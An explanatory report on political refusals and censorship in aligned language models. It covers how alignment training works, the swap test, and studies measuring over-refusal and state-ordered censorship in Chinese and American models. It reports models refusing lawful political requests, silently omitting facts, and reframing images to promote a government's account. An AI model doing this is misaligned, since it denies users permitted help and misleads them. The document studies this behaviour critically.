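# Whether safety-aligned language models act as safety agents or as propaganda engines

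## How alignment training works and where politics can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers call this further training alignment training and present much of it as a safety measure, for example to keep a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. But people also ask chatbots about elections, abortion, wars and heads of state, and refusals on these subjects are harder to interpret. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, asked whether a model that refuses is "exercising legitimate safety guardrails or engaging in censorship".

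Their title describes two ways an aligned model might act. One is as a safety agent, which refuses a request because it could hurt someone. For example, a safety agent refuses to help a user write a threatening letter to a senator, whichever party the senator belongs to. A restriction is a neutral safeguard if it depends on the possible harm and stays the same when only the political side or target changes. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) fits this description. The company wants people who ask Claude about politics to get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

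A propaganda engine would instead serve a political aim. Propaganda deliberately shapes many people's beliefs for such an aim, by means that avoid or weaken their own judgement, and a refusal can be one of those means. For example, describing a protest that a government wants to keep out of public discussion would not ordinarily endanger anyone. Refusing to describe it because the subject is politically sensitive is what Yadav and colleagues call hard censorship. A model can also answer but leave out the deaths or call the protesters rioters. This is soft censorship, which counting refusals cannot detect. A model can also fall between a safety agent and a propaganda engine, for example by favouring one side on taxation without anybody having planned it.

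### Helpful, honest and harmless

The usual statement of alignment training's goal comes from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpful means that the model makes a clear attempt at the task and asks when it lacks information. Honest means accurate, with the right degree of confidence, so that statements the model gives with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. Harmless combines two rather different requirements, that the model should politely refuse to assist in dangerous acts and that it should not be offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias".

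People of almost every political persuasion can agree about the dangerous acts, but parties disagree over the rule on offence, such as whether a harsh joke about a religion or a blunt argument against immigration counts as discriminatory. Askell and colleagues wrote that what people consider harmful varies across cultures, that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective, and that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. The goals also conflict, since helping one person can mean harming another, and someone has to decide on the compromise.

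Companies have since written longer statements, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The vocabulary seems to have changed more than the substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

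### Whose judgement enters at each stage

Training starts with an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting base model has no rules about politics and continues any text in the same vein, so given half a campaign speech, it writes the rest. The judgement that enters at this stage comes mainly from the people who wrote the source text, few of whom meant to instruct a chatbot. If the collection holds ten articles in favour of a carbon tax for every one against it, the base model will probably produce arguments in favour more readily. Engineers add their own judgement when they filter the collection, because they have to define hate speech in order to remove it. Yadav and colleagues list this filtering as one of the points where censorship can enter.

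Alignment training then usually begins with sample answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and the base model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. If a prompt asked whether abortion should be legal, a contractor could write an essay for one side, a list of arguments from both, or a polite refusal. Each is a political choice of a sort, and the model learns to copy the pattern.

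In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers instead of writing them. OpenAI's model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a human rater would prefer. The language model then answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training for harmlessness as well. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into using toxic language or helping with crimes such as a bank robbery, and compared two possible replies at each turn.

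The model is thus trained to match the raters' preferences. One summary of a strike might say that workers "demanded" a raise, and another that they "asked for" one. If raters lean slightly towards one wording across thousands of comparisons, the reward model will learn that preference. Ouyang and colleagues discuss whose preferences they were aligning the model to. Their raters were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single rater to save money, so the data would usually not show where raters disagreed.

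The researchers influenced the raters by writing their instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

Tam (2026) explains in *The Neutral Mask* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used it for Llama 3.1. This changes little politically, because somebody still picks the preferred answer. A larger change is the method behind current reasoning models, which rewards answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes a test. Few questions about justice or taxation have answers a computer can check, so training on political topics is likely to keep depending on raters and rule writers.

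With AI feedback, a model replaces the paid rater and compares answers using written principles, a method Anthropic introduced as constitutional AI. The judgement then depends mostly on the people who write the principles and, less directly, on whoever trained the model that applies them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude by default give balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. But people disagree about which terms are neutral, as with "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant". OpenAI involves a wider group in writing its principles. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from legal, policy and global affairs give input alongside the researchers.

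After training, a company can still change a chatbot's answers without changing the model. The company, or another business building on its model, can write a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the user's messages and usually hidden from the user. KnowTechie reported that Anthropic uses its system prompt to tell Claude not to offer "unsolicited political opinions". A political campaign could use one to tell a chatbot to argue for its platform. Askell and Carlsmith accept that businesses may want to alter Claude's even-handed default and think Claude should generally go along, within limits. OpenAI also lets developers and users explicitly ask for a point of view, but it has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

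Filters are programs, separate from the model, that inspect the user's message or the model's reply and can block either. A filter that blocked every message or reply naming a candidate would prevent most discussion of an election without changing the model.

Owners and governments can influence any of these stages. An owner picks the staff, the data and the rules. Hagendorff (2025) gives two examples in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. Meta announced that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove bias from its own, and Elon Musk's company xAI has tried to position its chatbot Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Governments can apply pressure or pass laws. When Anthropic publicised its work on political neutrality in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's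 intensifying campaign against "woke AI". In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to being open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws, which implies that it may make such changes.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Arguments about politics in chatbots often treat three separate claims as one: that alignment training encodes values, that those values favour one political side, and that somebody intends this.

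There is little room to dispute that alignment training encodes values. Most of the evidence is in developers' written principles, their instructions to raters and their own explanations. OpenAI describes what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". Askell and Carlsmith grant that their intentions for Claude's ethics are "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. This evidence does not establish a partisan tilt, however, since politeness and balance are also values.

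Researchers have to measure a model's answers to find out whether its values favour a political side. They can ask it political questions, or give it pairs of requests that differ only in the side they serve, and score the answers by a stated standard. Reading the rules is not enough, because a rule that demands balance can fail in practice, and rules can tilt the answers without mentioning politics. Hagendorff argues that a left lean follows from the goals themselves, since harmlessness and honesty overlap with left-wing principles. This argument implies that the answers of aligned models will lean left, which researchers can also check.

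Measuring a model's political slant does not show where the slant came from. Tam points out that it could come from the raters' preferences, the make-up of the source text or the alignment process itself. Comparing the same model before and after alignment training at least separates the effect of the source text from the other two.

Showing that a political slant is intended requires evidence about people, such as internal messages, instructions to raters, system prompts, laws, or an owner's public complaint followed by a change in the model. The model's answers cannot establish intent, however lopsided they are, because training can have effects that nobody intended. InstructGPT, for example, often hedged. Its answer to the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed was that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected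 that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. If so, the evasiveness was an accidental result of a deliberate instruction. A political slant could arise in the same way, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Spec.

A developer can intend to shape political answers without intending to favour a side. Anthropic openly trains Claude for political even-handedness, which means answering mirror-image requests from opposing sides with the same helpfulness, quality and tone. Meta said it aimed to correct a lean, though a critic might suspect that the correction will overshoot. A chatbot's owner can also intend a slant without producing one. A system prompt that ordered the chatbot to praise its owner's party would be strong evidence of that intent, even if the answers stayed the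 same.

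## Telling a safety refusal from political censorship

Chatbots usually decline requests with an apology and a vague reason. A model can give the same apology to a request for a bomb recipe and a question about a banned protest, so the wording seldom shows why it refused. Researchers learn more by comparing the refusal with the model's answers to similar requests.

A refusal is an answer in which a model declines all or part of a request, whatever the reason. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals by how they reach the user. The user may get an error, a preset message repeated word for word in reply to many different questions, or a refusal the model composed itself. Errors and preset messages usually come from a filter outside the model, while refusals in the model's own words come from its training. The type of refusal therefore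 helps show where a restriction was applied but not why, since a filter can block bomb recipes as easily as questions about Taiwan.

A restriction can treat all political sides alike without being a neutral safeguard. A model that refused every political question would treat all sides alike, but most of those questions cannot hurt anyone.

Hard censorship means refusing a request because it is politically sensitive. It need not involve a government or a plan. Noels and colleagues also use the word "censorship" whether or not it is deliberate.

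In soft censorship, the model answers but omits or distorts something. Noels and colleagues give the example of a description of Joseph Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. To measure omissions, they compared each model's description of a public figure with other models' descriptions, and counted an omission when a model left out something that most of the others mentioned. This method can't detect an omission that every model makes.

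Soft restrictions are also harder to detect automatically. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models and found that existing classification tools missed many evasive answers, so they trained their own. Their category of "soft moderation" also includes replies that few people would call censorship, such as referring a user to a mental-health helpline.

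### The swap test

The swap test checks whether politics affects an answer. A researcher writes a request, changes only the party, country or leader, sends both versions to the model and compares the replies. Because replies are partly random, the researcher should repeat the test or use many pairs of requests.

A model's two replies can differ because one request is more dangerous than the other, rather than because of censorship. Suppose one user asks how a gunman could have got past the guards and shot Abraham Lincoln at the theatre, and another asks how a gunman could get past the guards and shoot the current president at a theatre next month. A model that answers only the first question is justified in treating the two leaders differently, because Lincoln died in 1865 and can no longer be harmed. The researcher can confirm this with another swap that holds the harm constant, such as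 replacing the current president with the serving leader of another country. If the model refuses to help plan either shooting, its restriction is working as a neutral safeguard.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, report a pair of responses whose difference has no such justification. They asked Kimi, a Chinese model, to help organise a lawful petition. Kimi supplied a practical plan when the request named Canadian cities, but declined and directed the user to official channels when it named Chinese cities. Organising a petition is probably riskier in China, but that would justify a warning rather than a refusal, and the user could then decide whether to take the risk.

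The petition was part of a larger experiment with 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests. Liu and colleagues set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in invented towns, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They included the invented towns to check whether models react to place names in general. Four models from American companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 0.0% of the requests about foreign democracies and 0.3% of those about invented towns, but 22.9% of those about China. Chinese models refused far more in every setting, including 86.1% of the requests about China. So the American models also failed this swap test, although they would have passed easily if the researchers had compared only one democracy with another.

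A model's overall refusal rate cannot replace a test that swaps the countries in a prompt. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared models' answers to pairs of prompts about international conflicts in which the countries traded places. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, fully refused 21.1% of the time, and Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 22.2%. But Qwen refused only one version of a pair in 18.0% of cases, compared with 3.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, so its refusals depended much more on which country was which.

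Swapping the countries in a prompt can also change how plausible it is. If a prompt supposes that a large country has blockaded a small one, the reversed version may be so unlikely that a model rejects the premise. In 22.3% of the *Poli-Bias* pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of one version but not the other. The user still gets a worse answer in such a case, but the cause may be the implausible premise rather than a preference for one country.

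### Why some refusals are defensible whatever the politics

A model should refuse some political requests whichever side they serve. One example is a request for a letter telling a judge that people know where her children go to school. The letter would frighten the judge whether or not her ruling was wrong, so a model can refuse without taking a view on the ruling. Refusing also limits the user's political expression very little, because the model can still write an angry letter attacking the ruling. The same reasoning applies to a speech urging a crowd to burn down a polling station, or a hundred differently worded insults to send to one local councillor. In the last case, the model's speed adds to the harm, since a person would need hours to write that many messages.

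There is decent evidence that current models' refusals largely depend on how harmful the request is. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining or removing power. The models refused 3.1% of requests when the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% when someone else would lose power and the user would gain nothing, and 23.6% when the user would take power from someone else. All 24 models showed this order. The refusal rate for power grabs also rose with the number of people who would lose power, from 13.8% for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society.

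Martorell and colleagues then gave the user and the target nationalities on opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, and swapped them. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Both American and Chinese models still helped others take power from the United States slightly more readily than the reverse.

However, this design cannot detect a tendency to refuse whenever China comes up, because both versions of a pair mention both sides and the effect would cancel out. When Martorell and colleagues separated the two nationalities, they found more refusals of requests in which the user or the target came from China or one of its allies. This fits Liu and colleagues' result from American models.

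Other studies also find that models restrict dangerous material more than political material. Lipphardt and colleagues found that models moderated hate speech and generally unsafe requests more than political statements, although Chinese models put more weight on politics and religion. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested requests to satirise or justify violence and found that models largely refused them, whatever the speech laws of the country concerned.

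The safeguard view is weaker where people disagree about what counts as harm. A government can call a rude cartoon of its president incitement, but the cartoon threatens nobody, so a model that refuses to describe it isn't preventing harm. Attacks on religions are harder to judge. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the same instruction to criticise Islam and Christianity. For Islam, the model declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a short critique of particular laws and movements, but for Christianity it wrote a long attack under ten headings.

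GPT-5.5 failed the swap test on this pair. A defender could argue that an attack on Islam could do more harm in Western countries, where Muslims are a minority and more exposed to harassment. This is a real argument about harm, but it would have to apply equally to Christians in countries where they are the exposed minority. It also conflicts with GPT-5.5's stated reason, which covered every religion.

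### An experiment that masks the politics

To separate safety from censorship, Yadav and colleagues tried to remove the politics, rather than swap the political side, and see which refusals remained.

They built a collection of 3,600 prompts from two sources. Half came from tweets about Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia that the platform X had removed for breaking its rules or because a government had asked. A DeepSeek model rewrote each tweet as a direct request, such as one for evidence that Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdogan has lied to Western Muslims. The other half came from a public list of questions likely to trigger censorship in China, on subjects such as Tibet and the Hong Kong protests. The DeepSeek model moved their themes to other countries, including the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. One of the resulting prompts is a request for a plan for American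 protesters to regroup if the police arrest their leaders.

Yadav and colleagues sent the prompts to seven models, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into four classes. In a complete refusal, the model does not comply at all. In a partial refusal, it objects but gives some help. A non-refusal answers the request directly, and a failure is irrelevant or nonsensical. The refusal rate, Rr, leaves out the failures:

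Rr = complete refusals ÷ (complete refusals + partial refusals + non-refusals)

GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt and put them into a fixed question, "Can you answer questions about ...?" The request about the American protesters might become a question about whether the model can discuss protests and arrests in the United States. Yadav and colleagues count a complete refusal of this masked version as censorship, on the reasoning that the harmful intent has gone. The censorship rate, Rc, uses the same formula on the masked prompts. A third figure, which they call susceptibility, measures how far refusals fell:

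S = 1 − Rc/Rr

GPT-4o completely refused 37.4% of the original prompts and 7.0% of the masked ones, so S = 1 − 7.0/37.4, or about 81%. For the DeepSeek model, a version of Meta's Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, complete refusals fell from 25.8% to 11.8%, so S = 1 − 11.8/25.8, or about 54%. A low S is a bad sign because a larger share of the refusals remains after masking.

| Model | Rr (%) | Rc (%) | S (%) | Partial refusals, original → masked (%) |
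|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 | 89.6 | 9.3 → 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 | 57.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 | 87.5 | 18.9 → 16.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 | 65.6 | 20.2 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 | 97.1 | 9.3 → 19.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8 | 11.8 | 54.2 | 22.2 → 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 | 81.3 | 10.8 → 9.6 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the models practise some form of censorship, and that the DeepSeek model and Llama 3.1 8B do so actively. They also tried removing the concept of politics from the internal representations of two small models. Both then refused less often, and the drop was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B.

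### What the masked prompts can establish

The main difficulty is that the masking removes the task, along with any harm it could do, but leaves the political topic. "Can you answer questions about protests in the United States?" is still about politics. If a model refuses to write a threat against a minister but agrees to answer questions about him, its refusals will fall sharply under masking, as they should. The same will happen if a model refuses to write harmless criticism of the minister but says it can discuss him. The masked question cannot distinguish the two models, partly because answering yes doesn't commit a model to doing anything.

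Yadav and colleagues also interpret the result in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, they write that a decrease in refusals after masking suggests political censorship, since the model had been refusing prompts that were not inherently harmful. But in their formulas, they count the refusals that remain after masking as censorship. Llama 3.3 70B, whose refusals fell by 97%, would rank as the most censored model under the first interpretation and the least censored under the second.

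Even if we accept the formula, the low scores of the DeepSeek model and Llama 3.1 8B do not support Yadav and colleagues' suggestion that most of these models' refusals are associated with censorship. The DeepSeek model's S of 54% means that its masked refusal rate was 46% of its original rate, and the corresponding figure for Llama 3.1 8B is 42%, so both are below half.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B is even weaker. On the masked prompts, 87.1% of its answers were failures, compared with none on the original prompts. Its censorship rate of 26.7% was therefore calculated from only the remaining 13% of answers. Complete refusals made up only 3.5% of all its answers to masked prompts. Until somebody explains the failures, the 26.7% is not a usable estimate.

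Leaving partial refusals out of the count also changes the results a great deal. When complete and partial refusals are added together, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 16.6%, a relative drop of about 66%. The DeepSeek model's rate fell from 48.0% to 18.3%, a drop of about 62%, so most of the gap between the two models disappears. Mixtral's drop shrinks from 66% to 23%. The ranking depends too much on the definition of refusal to be a good basis for calling one model a censor and another a safety agent.

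Yadav and colleagues' findings about countries also conflict. They conclude that refusals do not differ across countries, yet they report statistically significant differences, with models complying most with prompts about the United States and France and refusing most with prompts about China and Russia. They seem to have meant that a model which refuses a lot for one country also refuses a lot for others, but such a model can still treat countries differently. Some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, because the DeepSeek model wrote new prompts for each country instead of reusing the same ones with only the country changed.

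Except for Llama 3.1 8B, the models completely refused between 1% and 12% of questions that only asked whether they could discuss a topic. GPT-4o completely refused about 250 of the 3,600. A few of these refusals may have other explanations, since the classification counts "I don't know" as a complete refusal and some of the removed tweets may have concerned violent or hateful subjects. But most are hard to see as preventing harm, so they are still reasonable evidence that these models avoided some political topics as such. The larger number of refusals that disappeared could have been due to safety, censorship or both.

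### Where newer models stand

Yadav and colleagues tested seven models, the newest from January 2025, so all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. Later studies give more direct evidence about political over-refusal, which means refusing political requests that could not plausibly hurt anyone.

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests of the same kind in *InfoOps Bench*. They took claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, left out any that a fact-check had found true, and asked models to write social media posts promoting the rest. They made the same request with 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. A model with a good safeguard should decline to promote the state-linked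 claims but write the other posts. The table shows the percentage of answers in which selected models wrote the post without toning down the claim.

| Model | State-campaign claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

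Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, wrote almost everything, so it showed no over-refusal and almost no safeguard. The two Claude models resisted the state campaigns best, but they also fell short on three in ten of the harmless facts. Haiku often wrote the post but added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judging model counted as weakening the claim, so many of these shortfalls were not outright refusals. Quelle and colleagues attribute Opus 5's result to broad political caution rather than censorship, because it did better on the facts critical of China than on the harmless ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash showed an extreme form of the opposite pattern, which suggests avoidance of a sensitive subject. It fell from 96% on harmless facts to 18% on those critical of China.

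Phan and colleagues measured caution across matched political topics such as gun control and gun rights. They scored each answer for direct, substantive help, and the leading models got between 64% and 88% of the possible score, with GPT-5.5 at 76%. They warn that a model can appear balanced by hedging on everything, so they scored balance of tone separately. Some models may rarely refuse one side and not the other. The developer's *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the model did this in 1.2% of political pairs.

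Estimates of how often models refuse political requests vary widely. *That Violates My Policies*, The Future of Free Speech's review of models from eight companies, found that outright refusal of contentious political prompts had become rare, though models were still more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case. SpeechMap, an open research project that asks models to write contentious speech, found outright denials in 28% of 569,000 responses and evasive answers in another 7%. Part of the gap is probably due to age, since SpeechMap's total covers 269 models, many of them old. But some recent models also complete few of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed only 29%, while xAI's Grok 4.20 completed 98% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. Some of SpeechMap's requests are deliberately offensive, so not every refusal is an over-refusal.

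These figures also depend on which model judges the answers. When SpeechMap compared possible judges, most agreed with its existing one on slightly less than 80% of a test sample, and most of the disagreement was over evasive answers. Changing judges hardly moved its overall totals, but it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 27% to 21% for the same answers. Gaps of a few points between companies therefore mean little. The difference that Liu and colleagues found in American models, between almost no refusals and 22.9%, is much too large for the choice of judge to explain. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a similar gap, with refusals of 14% for countries with permissive speech laws and 34% for restrictive ones.

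A developer may be able to reduce a model's political refusals without weakening its safeguards. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers reduced the political refusals of Chinese models while keeping 99% of their performance on a standard safety test. If developers can reduce political refusals while largely preserving safety refusals, a company cannot easily defend silence on a harmless political subject as an unavoidable consequence of refusing to help with violence.

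## Censorship ordered by a state and censorship by proxy

The Chinese government requires companies to keep certain political content out of their models' answers, and it can fine or shut down those that don't comply. American companies have no such duty, but some of their models also refuse to help people criticise the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. Censorship by proxy occurs when a model applies a government's speech restrictions to users who are not subject to them.

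The same model can carry out both state-ordered censorship and censorship by proxy. A Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre with a student in Shanghai is applying the law of the student's own country. The same refusal to a student in Toronto is censorship by proxy. Researchers have much better evidence about the causes of censorship in Chinese models than in others, because they can compare the Chinese models' answers with a written law.

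### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the Measures extend China's existing system for social media, in which companies censor content and the state checks their work. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Most countries restrict incitement in some form, but a ban on harming the nation's image can also cover accurate content, such as a factual account of a massacre.

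Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before launch, their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under Article 21, providers that break the rules face penalties under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava.

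CEIAS also describes the technical standards behind the approval process. A provider submits a test set of 2,000 questions covering several kinds of risk, including violations of core socialist values. For at least 90% of them, the model must either refuse or answer within limits the state approves. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The lists are secret, but they probably include the names of top leaders and words such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Tibet.

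The 5% limit may do little to discourage over-refusal. CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a company could fill that part of the test with questions about cooking and train its model to refuse anything close to politics. It would have reason to do so, since it could lose its licence over a forbidden answer but risks very little by refusing unnecessarily.

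The regulator also intervenes after launch. It ran a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025 and reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The campaign report and the text of the Measures are direct evidence that the state intends to restrict political answers.

### Testing Chinese models on Chinese politics

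Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones in 2023 and 2025 by asking them 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports on China, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations because answers vary.

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even not counting refusals.

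The evidence on errors is weaker. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example by not mentioning that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the GPT models. Some errors may also come from ignorance. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship, but models also invent biographies for people they know little about.

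Pan and Xu used 30 of the 145 questions as a control, because Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker technology or customers with different tastes. These questions covered less sensitive subjects that people can look up on Baidu, China's censored search engine. If Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious, they should have refused these questions too, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on them.

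However, the control cannot rule out censored training data as the cause. Chinese censors have removed a great deal of writing about protests and dissidents, so a model trained on what remains would have the least information about those subjects. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by also asking the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have done far better in English. They refused somewhat less often, but the drop was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

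ChatGLM's low refusal rate also suggests that regulation plays a role, because Pan and Xu used a version from before the Measures took effect. However, the model was developed at a university, which could also explain the low rate. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still the most likely explanation for much of the gap, given the approval test and the regulator's own reports.

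### What newer Chinese models refuse and how they answer

In the experiment with lawful political requests described earlier, Liu and colleagues tested more recent Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. These models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, compared with 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented town.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. Half the requests only expressed a political opinion, and half involved organising other people. Some requests supported the government and others opposed it. The table shows the percentage of requests that the Chinese models refused, averaged over all three settings.

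| Request | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6 | 53.7 |
| Opposes the government | 41.7 | 65.7 |

Requests to organise raised refusals more than opposition to the government did, so the models refused to help with a pro-government rally more often than they refused to criticise the government. When the activity had no political content, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. Earlier research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors left much criticism alone and concentrated on posts that could bring people together, because a crowd can threaten a government more than a complaint can.

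The models were still less selective than the social media censors, refusing 42% of plain criticism. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly classified 95.2% of the plain criticism as not mobilising anyone, so confusion between criticism and organising does not explain the refusals. Developers may have made the models refuse broadly because they fear the regulator, but Liu and colleagues could not separate this from the effects of ordinary safety training or of the source text.

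When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers, compared with 2% in English, avoided the task without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of soft censorship in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, mostly by showing them politically sensitive photographs and asking for a description. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the Chinese government's account. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade. The table shows the results for four successive models from Alibaba.

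| Model | Refusals (%) | Answers promoting the official account (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6 | 33.0 |

Alibaba's refusals roughly halved between the first model and the last. The other column suggests that its censorship nevertheless grew and became harder for users to notice, since a person who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

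The exact figures are uncertain. The models differ in size and design as well as age, and all are small versions that anyone can download, so Alibaba's largest models may behave differently. Three human experts often disagreed about whether a description promoted an official account. The judging model flagged fewer than half of the answers that at least two of them flagged, so the true rates are probably higher. With a second judging model, the difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller, but in the same direction.

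### Home audiences in six languages

Some models from developers outside China are also cautious about politics at home. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers. They used the six official UN languages, where a model supported them, and analysed 156,486 answers, 3.3% of which were refusals.

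The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and at very high rates when the question was in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out accusations that most other models mentioned. Noels and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft censorship are mainly tailored to each provider's home audience.

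This holds better for some models than for others. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not in Chinese. The evidence on omissions is thin because enough models agreed on a crime or a good deed for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures. A model that left out the accusation for one of those nine would have an omission rate of 11%.

A model's caution about its own country also doesn't prove that the state ordered it. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A company can restrict answers about its own country's politicians because it fears bad publicity or wants to avoid errors during an election. To attribute a restriction to the state, researchers need evidence beyond the refusals, such as China's Measures.

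### How the restrictions reach other countries

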